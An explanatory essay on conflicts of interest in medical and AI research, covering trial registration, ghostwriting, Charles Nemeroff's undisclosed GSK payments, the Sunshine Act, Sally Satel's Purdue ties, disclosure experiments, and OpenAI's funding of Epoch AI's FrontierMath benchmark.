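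In the US, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, except the earliest safety tests, and to post summary results, normally within a year of the trial's completion. Sponsors who fail to do so risk fines of up to $10,000 a day.

### Fewer positive results after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, provided striking evidence that registration matters. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later.

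Registration is a natural explanation for the lower success rate after 2000. Before then, investigators could look through their results and present the best one as the main finding. Afterwards, they had already named the primary outcome publicly. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose among outcomes, they could have claimed success in about half of these trials, close to the earlier rate.

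By the 2000s, patients in the comparison groups were also receiving better routine treatment, including cholesterol and blood pressure drugs that earlier trials had shown to work, so a new treatment had less room to improve on it. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations, because the later trials were no more likely to compare a treatment with another drug instead of a placebo, and a company's share in the funding made no difference. But the register opened only in 2000, so none of the earlier trials could have used it, and nobody can separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around the same time. The drop also came before the ICMJE's requirement took effect, so the requirement can't have started it.

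A comparison of trials from the same period points to a much smaller effect. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) studied 1,122 published trials, 593 of them registered. Registered trials were about 13% less likely to report a positive result. The difference was about the same whether investigators registered before the trial or after it began. If registration worked by fixing outcomes in advance, we would expect a larger difference for trials registered beforehand. Careful investigators may be more likely both to register and to report disappointing results. Among industry-funded trials, the team found no difference, though the estimate was imprecise.

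These findings limit the case for registration as a remedy for company influence. Kaplan and Irvin studied government trials, and their results suggest that academics with no marketing department behind them had also been choosing favourable outcomes. Those results don't show whether registration made company trials more honest, and Odutayo and colleagues' figures give no sign that it did.

### Outcomes that still change and results that never appear

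Trial registration exposes switched outcomes only if someone compares the published paper with the register. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) found that investigators had adequately registered only 147 of 323 trials, and that 46 of those 147 reported a different primary outcome from the registered one. Where they could judge the effect of the change, it usually favoured a statistically significant result.

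Ten years later, in *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 new trials in five leading general medical journals as they appeared. They found problems serious enough to write to the journal about 58 of them. The journals published 23 of the letters. Some published none, and one published all it received. All five had endorsed reporting standards that forbid undeclared changes. The ICMJE's text makes authors, not editors, responsible for explaining differences between a register and an article.

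Compliance with the reporting law has improved, but a large gap remained when researchers last measured it in detail. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell et al., 2015) found that sponsors had reported results within a year for 13% of trials completed between 2008 and 2012. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials due to report after a 2017 regulation clarified the law, and found that sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and 64% overall. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they have staff for regulatory paperwork and more to lose from a fine. Fines were still unlikely, since the FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021.

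More basically, the registration rule covers only trials. Most of the ghostwritten articles in the Merck and Wyeth files were reviews and commentaries, which the ICMJE does not require to be registered. A company that cannot easily change a trial's primary outcome can still commission a review arguing that the outcome doesn't matter.

### Litigation as the means of detection

Journals and universities have exposed few cases of company ghostwriting on their own. Bosch and colleagues list six drugs or drug combinations for which US litigation had documented ghostwriting by 2012, including Vioxx, paroxetine, Wyeth's Prempro and the epilepsy drug gabapentin. They say the files on another five remained under court seal. The warfarin paper that Adriane Fugh-Berman refused is a rare case that came to light without a lawsuit.

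Lawsuits expose ghostwriting only when someone has suffered an injury serious enough to sue over, a lawyer has searched the company's files for publication plans, and a judge has let the public see them. A ghostwritten article that wasted money or slightly exaggerated a benefit would probably never be exposed. The process is also slow. The glyphosate review was retracted 25 years after it was published. Public registers of payments help little, because a guest author who takes no fee, as seems to have been usual at Wyeth, has no payment to declare.

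Journals can impose sanctions when ghostwriting is exposed. The World Association of Medical Editors advises a journal to publish a notice naming the companies and the submitting author, and to tell the author's university. *PLoS Medicine* has called for retraction and a ban on future submissions. But Stern and Lemmens (2011), in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, doubt that journals will act effectively, because some editors do not see policing authorship as their job and journals earn money from advertisements and from reprints that companies buy.

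Universities had few explicit rules to apply. Lacasse and Leo (2010), in *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States*, searched the published policies of the 50 leading centres and found that only about one in four prohibited ghostwriting. They urged the rest to ban it. According to Stern and Lemmens, institutions hesitate to act because the guest's part in a paper may be unclear, the accused are often successful researchers who bring in grants, and punishing them could draw attention to laboratory heads who routinely put their names on their staff's work. In 2011 the two lawyers knew of no public sanction against an academic for signing a ghostwritten paper. McGill reprimanded Sherwin but kept its findings confidential.

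Prosecutors have had more success with companies. In 2008 Merck agreed to pay $58 million to settle claims by about 30 US states over its Vioxx advertising, and the terms included a ban on ghostwriting. GSK's 2012 settlement came with a corporate integrity agreement, a contract in which a company accepts outside monitoring so that it can keep selling to government health programmes. The agreement covered GSK's publication policies as well as its sales methods. ISMPP tells its members that such agreements may override the industry code, and that companies bound by them may have been unable to pay authors at all. Unlike the journals' rules, these terms carry real penalties, but they bind only the company that signed them and typically expire after about five years.

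### Suing the guest authors

The lawyers Stern and Lemmens argue that academics who act as guest authors commit fraud and should be legally liable for it. Many journals require every author to sign a form confirming that they meet the ICMJE criteria. A guest author who signs it makes a false statement to gain something of value, a publication that counts towards promotion and grants. This harms readers, who pay for a journal believing that its articles follow its rules.

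In "Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting" (2011), Simon Stern and Trudo Lemmens suggest that readers bring a class action under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a US law on organised crime. A guest author who signed two or more articles for the same product within ten years could meet the law's requirement of repeated conduct. A successful claim triples the damages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that plaintiffs need not show they personally relied on the false statement. If a subscription costs $100 and the journal publishes 100 articles a year, each subscriber loses about $1 on a ghostwritten article. Stern and Lemmens expect the threat of a lawsuit to deter academics more than the money would.

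Stern and Lemmens also found a precedent for holding a company to account for ghostwriting. In the 1920s employees of Hartford-Empire, a maker of glass machinery, wrote an article praising the company's own method and persuaded William Clarke, the president of a glassworkers' union, to sign it. The company used the article to obtain a patent, and an appeals court later quoted it in ruling against a competitor, Hazel-Atlas. Hazel-Atlas suspected that Clarke had not written the article and interviewed him, but he did not admit it. The facts emerged in a separate government antitrust case, and in 1944 the Supreme Court set the judgment aside because it had been obtained by fraud on the court. Stern and Lemmens think the same doctrine could apply when a drug maker's lawyers cite articles that the company had ghostwritten.

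Bosch and colleagues support the aim but doubt that any law firm would take on the readers' class action, since the theory is new and the damages are small even when tripled. They would instead add guest authors to the injury suits that patients already bring against manufacturers, where damages are large and the extra cost is minor. They also point to the False Claims Act, which penalises those who cause the government to pay improper claims and rewards people who report such conduct. The gabapentin case, which included allegations that doctors took money to sign ghostwritten articles, cost Pfizer $430 million in 2004, of which $24.6 million went to the whistleblower. Two of the three authors have a professional interest in such cases, since Esfandiari works for a law firm and McHenry has advised one that sues drug makers. Still, Bosch and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that they knew of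 no case in which anyone had sued a guest author. George Murgatroyd's failed suit over Study 329 also rested on the harm to paying readers, but it targeted the journal's owner and publisher.

Companies might answer that the US Constitution protects anonymous speech. Bosch and colleagues reply that this protection is weaker for speech that promotes a product and does not cover fraud. Proving fraud is a harder problem, because fraud requires a knowingly false statement and an author could easily believe that some comments on a draft were "substantial" under the ICMJE's wording. Sandra Leiblum, who made DesignWrite correct its errors before agreeing to sign, could probably have completed the form in good faith. Fraud could be proved against guest authors who changed nothing, provided that the drafts survived.

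## Paid medical experts and public registers of payments

Journal rules on authorship rely on authors' own reports, and until 2008 the rules on company payments had the same weakness. American academics with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had to tell their university about any company interest worth at least $10,000, and the university had to manage the conflict. In 2008 Charles Grassley of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, checked some of these declarations by asking drug companies what they had paid the academics.

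### What Charles Nemeroff declared

The best-known case concerned Charles Nemeroff, who chaired the psychiatry department at Emory University in Atlanta. From 2003 to 2008 he led a research project on five experimental GSK antidepressants, and NIH budgeted about $3.95 million for the project. During the same period GSK paid him, usually $3,500 per talk, to promote drugs it already sold, including Paxil, the antidepressant in Study 329. *Payments to Physicians* (Grassley, 2008) compared the NIH grant with the GSK payments.

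| Year | Nemeroff's declaration | Paid, according to GSK |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | No amount given | $190,918 |
| 2001 | No amount given | $135,460 |
| 2002 | $15,000 | $232,248 |
| 2003 | Company not listed | $119,756 |
| 2004 | $9,999 | $171,031 |
| 2005 | $9,999 | $78,097 |
| 2006 | No amount given | $32,978 |

In June 2004 an Emory committee concluded that Nemeroff had failed to disclose his potential conflicts. On 6 July he promised to keep his consulting for GSK under $10,000 a year. On 12 July the company paid him $3,500 for a talk on Paxil at a restaurant in Las Vegas, and the next day it paid him $7,000 for two more talks. He turned down a GSK advisory meeting that November, citing the conflict of interest. The day after the meeting ended, GSK paid him $10,500 for three sessions in St. Louis.

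Nobody responsible for checking had the company's figures. Emory relied on Nemeroff's promise and told him in October 2004 that he had no conflict. Emory was also due to receive about $1.35 million from the grant for overheads, which gave it a reason not to press him. NIH left enforcement to the universities, its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Doctor accused in Congress' probe*). According to Grassley (2009), NIH generally did not know about Nemeroff's conflicts until the senator made them public.

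Nemeroff said he had believed the talks were educational lectures, which Emory did not require him to disclose. Pink Sheet's *Sunshine rules ensnare Emory department chair* reports that Emory investigated and found more than 250 talks and more than $800,000 in undeclared GSK income between 2000 and 2005. In a letter to NIH about a new grant to Nemeroff, Grassley (2012) put the undeclared total at nearly $1.2 million. Emory found no evidence that the money had biased his research or affected the care of patients in his trials. But the talks were more likely to influence the doctors who heard them. GSK ran a programme called PsychNet, where Nemeroff, the guest speaker, trained doctors to "help build Paxil advocacy". The doctors agreed in writing not to reveal what GSK paid them.

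### Why companies have to report

Grassley and a Democratic colleague, Herb Kohl, had introduced a bill in 2007 to make companies publish their payments to doctors. The inquiry gave them examples to support it, and in 2010 Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act as part of the Affordable Care Act. Companies began recording payments in August 2013. In September 2014 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes, put the first records online in a database called Open Payments.

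The law requires makers of drugs, medical devices, biological products and medical supplies to report the value, nature and purpose of each payment or gift. They must also report whether it was a research payment, an ownership stake or a "general" payment, which covers everything else. The reporting threshold was originally $10. According to CMS's *Data Collection*, the agency adjusts it every year for inflation, and companies must report even smaller amounts once a recipient's total for the year passes a set limit. The recipients covered are physicians, teaching hospitals and, since 2021, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. Fines can reach $1.15 million.

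The Nemeroff case shows why the duty to report falls on the payer. GSK recorded even the $505.40 in expenses for the Las Vegas talk, while Nemeroff declared a figure one dollar under the limit for two consecutive years. Under the Act, the company must report a payment even if the doctor forgets it or thinks of a promotional talk as education. Regulators also have far fewer companies than doctors to supervise.

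In most countries with a register, the drug industry's own association runs it. Many of these registers let doctors opt out, which leaves large gaps. In the United Kingdom, companies report only about 55% of payments under an individual's name, according to the review *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*.

CMS's *Data Overview* puts total American payments for 2025 at $14.67 billion, of which $9.5 billion was for research. General payments, which include meals, travel and fees for speaking and consulting, were $3.92 billion, up from $3.33 billion the previous year (CMS, 2025). The professional association PALTmed notes that the 2025 records cover 667,898 physicians and 362,261 other clinicians. Companies clearly still pay doctors when the payments are made public, though we cannot tell from the totals how much they would have paid in secret.

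### Purdue and Sally Satel's columns

Open Payments covers few of the ways a company can support an expert. In October 2004 *The New York Times* published an essay by Sally Satel, a psychiatrist, who argued that prosecutors were pursuing doctors too zealously over opioid painkillers and that some patients needed large doses. The newspaper described Satel as a resident scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

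In 2019 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported ties to Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, that Satel's essay had left out. Purdue had given AEI $50,000 a year since 2003, and more than $800,000 in all. The essay described an unnamed colleague whose patient needed "staggering" doses to get out of bed. An unpublished draft identified the colleague as Sidney Schnoll, then Purdue's executive medical director. The essay also cited a study of overdose deaths that Purdue had funded and its employees and consultants had written. A month before publication, Satel had sent a draft to Purdue's lobbyist, Burt Rosen, asking whether it "seems imbalanced".

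Purdue's contact with Satel went back to 2001, when its public relations firm, Dezenhall Resources, took her to lunch. The firm told Purdue that she had read its "debunking package" and wanted to write an opinion piece about patients losing pain treatment because of drug abusers. *The Boston Globe* published her article defending OxyContin a month later. In 2003 the firm recommended Satel to a national radio programme and, with Purdue executives, helped prepare her for it. Over almost two decades she made similar arguments in more than a dozen articles and broadcasts without mentioning any connection to Purdue.

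Satel told ProPublica that she reached her conclusions independently and accepted no industry payment for her work. She said she "had no idea" that Purdue funded AEI, because she deliberately avoids learning who the institute's donors are. She did not remember sending Rosen the draft and called it "very atypical". But emails show that she sent Purdue a draft of another article in 2016, which she said was to check facts. She said she had not mentioned who funded the study because she cites peer-reviewed papers by title. AEI said its scholars reach their own conclusions, and Schnoll said that Satel, an old friend, had described his patient accurately.

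Monsanto drafted a Forbes column for Henry Miller, but ProPublica did not report that Purdue wrote any of these columns. Satel was a sponsored expert whose employer, AEI, took Purdue's money. If she did not know about the payments, she could truthfully have told an editor that she had no conflict of interest, even on a stricter declaration form. A public record of Purdue's payments to AEI would have revealed them whether or not she knew. But not knowing who AEI's donors were would not explain why readers never learned that Schnoll worked for Purdue. Satel said she did not remember why the essay left out his name.

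### Payments and prescriptions after disclosure

Public disclosure began at different times in different states, which lets researchers estimate its effects. Massachusetts, Minnesota, Vermont and a few other states had their own laws before the federal Act, and legal settlements had already forced several companies to publish their payments nationwide. Most studies compare the change over time in states where public disclosure was new with the change in states where it was not. This comparison removes any trend that affects both groups equally.

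Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, examined $316 million that 12 companies paid to 316,622 physicians between 2009 and 2011. In the three states that made payments public, doctors accepted fewer payments below $100, but those who took larger sums received more. Payments in states where companies reported only to the authorities were indistinguishable from those in states with no disclosure law. Both kinds of reporting required paperwork from companies, so small payments probably fell because doctors did not want the public to see them accepting small gifts. Payments for speaking and meals fell, while consulting payments rose. Companies may have relabelled some payments, since they choose the categories and the contracts are usually private.

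Studies of the federal Act have found modest effects on payments. In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) tracked what four large drug makers spent on doctors' meals and travel from 2012 to 2019. After the Act, the number of doctors accepting meals fell more in states bordering Massachusetts or Minnesota than in those two states, which already had disclosure laws. The difference was nearly 900 doctors a year for the average bordering state. Travel payments did not clearly change.

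In *From symbolism to substance* (2025), Cheng, Duan and Zhou credited Massachusetts's own law with a 44% cut in travel payments and found little effect from weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia. They argue that disclosure works only with public data and enforcement. However, the 44% is how much travel payments fell in Maryland relative to Massachusetts after the federal Act covered both, and it comes from only these two states over four years. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021), Guo, Sriram and Manchanda tracked payments to 50,000 physicians for 16 diabetes drugs and found no significant average change. Payments may have risen for the more expensive drugs and the heaviest prescribers.

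The strongest evidence that doctors changed their prescribing also comes from Massachusetts. Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin compared about 2,700 physicians at its academic medical centres with about 2,600 in four other states, for two years before and after the 2009 law. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports that the Massachusetts doctors wrote about 4% fewer prescriptions for marketed brand-name drugs, or 135,000 fewer. The doctors who were paid most did not change their prescribing. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared doctors on either side of the state's borders and found that prescriptions fell for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. But the law also banned gifts and restricted meals, so neither result measures the effect of disclosure alone.

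The newest and largest study, *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that extending the Act to nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2021 had almost no effect on generic prescribing. It compared these clinicians with physicians, whom the law already covered, using records of 10.1 billion prescription claims from 2016 to 2022. The share of generic drugs rose by 0.23 percentage points more among the newly covered clinicians, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of these clinicians' prescriptions, which left little room for an increase, and companies had paid them much less than they paid physicians. The study shows that adding these clinicians to an established register achieved little, but it does not show that the original Act failed.

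### Public trust

Supporters of the Act hoped that openness would strengthen patients' trust. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, surveyed Americans in September 2014, around the first publication of the data, and again two years later. They analysed the answers of 1,388 people who still had the same doctor, measuring trust on a scale from 5 to 25. Trust in one's own doctor, which started at about 20.5, fell by 0.56 points more in states where public disclosure was new than in the three states that already had it, and trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points more.

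These changes are small, and only 144 of the respondents lived in the three comparison states. They are still awkward for supporters of the Act, because trust fell whether or not people knew that their own doctor had taken money. In earlier surveys, under 5% of adults knew about their doctors' payments or had used the website. The researchers suggest that people may have reacted to critical news coverage of the largest payments. If so, doctors who had accepted nothing also lost some trust, although patients may have trusted doctors too much beforehand.

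### How readers and advisers respond

Disclosure might still help doctors reading a journal article, even if few patients use the register. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this in 2012 by asking 269 internists to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They varied the quality of the trial's methods and the funding statement, which named a drug company, named NIH or was missing. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had more confidence in better-designed trials but less in company-funded ones. Their odds of prescribing the drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

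Kesselheim's team worried that doctors would discount good trials along with bad ones. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) summarises their view as being that a trial's methods should count for more than its funding. But readers know the methods only from the article, and in Study 329 the article misdescribed them, so some suspicion of the sponsor is reasonable. The experiment shows that doctors trusted company-funded trials less, but it cannot show whether they discounted them by the right amount, because the drugs were invented and had no true effect to compare with the doctors' judgements. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the participants knew the trials were fictitious and that the study was about funding, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

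Other experiments with doctors have not found the same effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing either in an abstract greatly affected the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. Dutch psychiatrists in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* judged a fictitious antipsychotic trial much the same with or without a funding disclosure, despite their critical attitudes towards the industry. They were more sceptical when the result was positive.

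Leslie John and colleagues reported the most realistic test of disclosure in the *BMJ* in 2019. At the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, they randomly chose which peer reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements while assessing real submissions. Reviewers who saw the statements gave almost the same quality ratings as those who did not, even when the authors had declared company ties. The reviewers may have judged correctly that the ties had not damaged those papers, or they may not have known how to use the information.

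Disclosure can also change what the adviser says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they could see only from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When the latter knew that their conflict of interest would be disclosed, they suggested about $24. Guessers who were told of the conflict allowed for the bias, but not by enough, and did worse than those who were not told.

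Cain's thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, offers explanations for the result. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect guessers to discount their advice, or may feel that a warning has freed them from the duty to be fair. Guessers find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain adds that disclosure may put pressure on the listener, since rejecting the advice then means openly refusing to serve the adviser's interest.

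The participants were strangers with no reputation to protect, whereas a doctor expects to see the patient again and can lose a licence. Some researchers therefore think that feedback, sanctions and professional norms would prevent this effect in practice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments in which disclosure helps are also unrealistic, because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying. Most biased doctors believe their own advice. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point applies to Satel, whose readers would have had no lie to detect. The coin experiment shows that disclosure can make advice worse, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in medicine.

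### Records that other people can check

Readers of a conflict-of-interest statement have to judge for themselves how much the money changed the article, usually without knowing what the author would have written otherwise. Two careful readers could reasonably discount the same article by very different amounts, and the experiments suggest that many professionals do not discount it at all.

A public register lets outsiders compare payments with other records without relying on doctors' own accounts. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry*, linked Open Payments to the government's prescribing data for 725,169 clinicians and found that those who received more money tended to have higher prescribing costs. This does not prove that the payments caused the higher costs, since companies may seek out doctors who already favour expensive drugs. According to a CMS search page,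 medical journals published 786 articles about Open Payments over ten years.

Journalists have used the register to check what authors declare, so readers can learn of undisclosed payments without searching it themselves. In 2018 *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had not disclosed company ties in dozens of articles. He resigned within days.

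Food companies have no equivalent duty to report payments. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, and found that 13 had authors with undisclosed conflicts of interest, which readers therefore could not take into account. Of the 22 reviews by authors with ties to the food industry, 18 reached favourable conclusions, compared with one of the nine by authors without such ties. The sample is small, and the comparison cannot show whether the money influenced the authors or went to people who already held favourable views.

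Even for drug makers, Open Payments leaves out grants to think tanks and payments to medical communication companies, such as those Wyeth made to DesignWrite. Purdue's payments of $50,000 a year to AEI became public through leaked documents and litigation, 15 years after Satel's essay in the *Times*.

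## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a lab

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for scoring and comparing AI models. OpenAI's payments became public much sooner than Purdue's, in December 2024, about six weeks after the benchmark was published. That same day, OpenAI used a FrontierMath score to promote a new model.

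### What FrontierMath measures

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath and kept them unpublished so that they would not appear in models' training data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. The original 300 problems make up Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. In 2025 Epoch added 50 research-level problems as Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned.

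When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, no model could solve more than about 2% of it. Mathematical reasoning was a known weakness of language models, so a sudden rise in scores would suggest that AI was advancing faster than people had assumed. Epoch AI also wanted people outside the field to use its figures, arguing that policymakers and journalists get only a limited and delayed view of AI development and that decisions on investment and governance need better data. Our World in Data now charts the scores for general readers in *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). An inflated score would therefore mislead many people who could not judge the problems themselves, and could shift any capability forecast that relied on it.

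### How the funding came out

Epoch's paper of November 2024 did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch revised its paper the same day, adding a footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen most of the answers.

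In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with at least human-level abilities. Marcus said OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to look "closer to AGI than they actually are".

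Epoch AI set out most of the terms later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Besiroglu had already described the promise about training.

| Subject | What Epoch and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and owns them |
| Access | OpenAI gets every problem and solution, except that for a "holdout set" of 50 it gets the problems without the solutions |
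| Testing | Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results |
| Other companies | Epoch may not show them the problems or answers without OpenAI's written permission |
| Naming OpenAI in public | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission |
| Telling the contributors | Epoch was free to tell them that an AI company was paying |
| Training | OpenAI promised verbally not to train models on the material |

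Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 presentation. OpenAI therefore controlled when the public learned who had paid. But the contract does not explain why many contributors did not know that any AI company was involved. Epoch told some of them that a lab was paying, without naming it, and did not tell the rest. Most believed that only Epoch would use their problems. Some would probably have refused to take part had they known, because they did not want to help a lab build stronger models.

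The promise not to train on the problems still allowed OpenAI to test many experimental versions of a model on them and keep whichever changes raised the score. Other labs could not do this, because Epoch could not give them the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. That is plausible for o3, because OpenAI received the problems only a few months before the announcement.

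### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model independently. OpenAI released o3 in April, and Epoch published its own result on 18 April. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that the model scored about 10%.

OpenAI's test and Epoch's differed in several ways that involve no cheating, including how much computing power the model used on each problem. More computing power often lets a model solve more problems. When Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the 25%, he said that OpenAI had reached it "in aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana calls the figure a likely upper bound and reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. In his presentation, though, Chen compared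 the 25% with the 2% scored by "all offerings out there", which set a compute-heavy internal run against products that anyone could use.

Epoch's own settings may have held o3 back as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model may process per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it. o3 was tested under the old limit.

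The model had also changed. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, told viewers the company had tuned the released o3 to be cheaper and more useful in general. The ARC Prize Foundation's tests support this explanation. The released o3 did significantly worse on the foundation's reasoning puzzles than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

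Finally, OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. Epoch adds that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and check its work. Epoch had no part in the December test, so it could not work out how much each difference contributed to the 15-point gap. Both figures may be accurate for the conditions behind them, but the 25% was the score of a model that the public never got, run at a cost that OpenAI left out of its headline.

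### Whether access to the answers helped

In January 2025, the economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the holdout set was a sham, because OpenAI would have the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, just as Epoch could. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently. That prediction proved wrong in April, when Epoch tested o3. But the test did not answer his objection about the holdout set, because it covered all 290 problems and OpenAI had the solutions to most of them.

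Tier 4 gives a better test than Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI had all 290 questions and 237 of the solutions. By early 2026 OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of Tier 4's 48 private problems, and Epoch had withheld both for the other 20. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions it held, they should do better on those 28 problems than on the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison for two OpenAI models.

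| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did worse on the problems OpenAI had. Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro, meaning no sign that its score depended on problems it had already seen. The Tiers 1 to 3 result points the other way, but Epoch found that neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, fits the Tier 4 pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved came from the 20 that Epoch had kept back.

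The comparison has limits. The held-back Tier 4 problems may be easier. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's servers also received those questions, though not the answers. All of these models came out after o3, so their results cannot directly confirm the December 2024 score. Still, no evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the best available test suggests it did not.

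Labs without OpenAI's access have since done far better than o3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 in Epoch's tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both leaderboards in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Those June scores came from a corrected version of the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch released version 2, which corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in all. Models ranked in much the same order as before, but their scores were higher across the board. Some answers previously marked wrong had been right. One of the few problems Epoch had published as examples contained a mistake in the question, and several models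 had correctly solved the question as written.

The errors probably lowered the early scores, including both figures for o3, whereas critics in January 2025 had worried that OpenAI's access had raised its score. The extent of the errors also shows how little disclosure can reveal about quality. Readers who knew who had paid for FrontierMath still could not find the errors, because Epoch had to keep almost all the problems private to stop models from training on them. As with the patient records in Study 329, few outsiders could check the material, and the faults emerged only when someone with access checked it item by item.

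### Scores since then

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in September 2026 that the new model had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which means it solved all but one of the 41 private problems left in that tier. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the model also set a record on an independent index, which Epoch calculates from many mathematics benchmarks.

These results make the argument over o3 seem minor. People who thought the 25% score meant models would soon solve most of FrontierMath were right, even though the o3 that OpenAI released could not match that score under Epoch's conditions. The results do not excuse the secrecy, because nobody could know in December 2024 how quickly other models would catch up.

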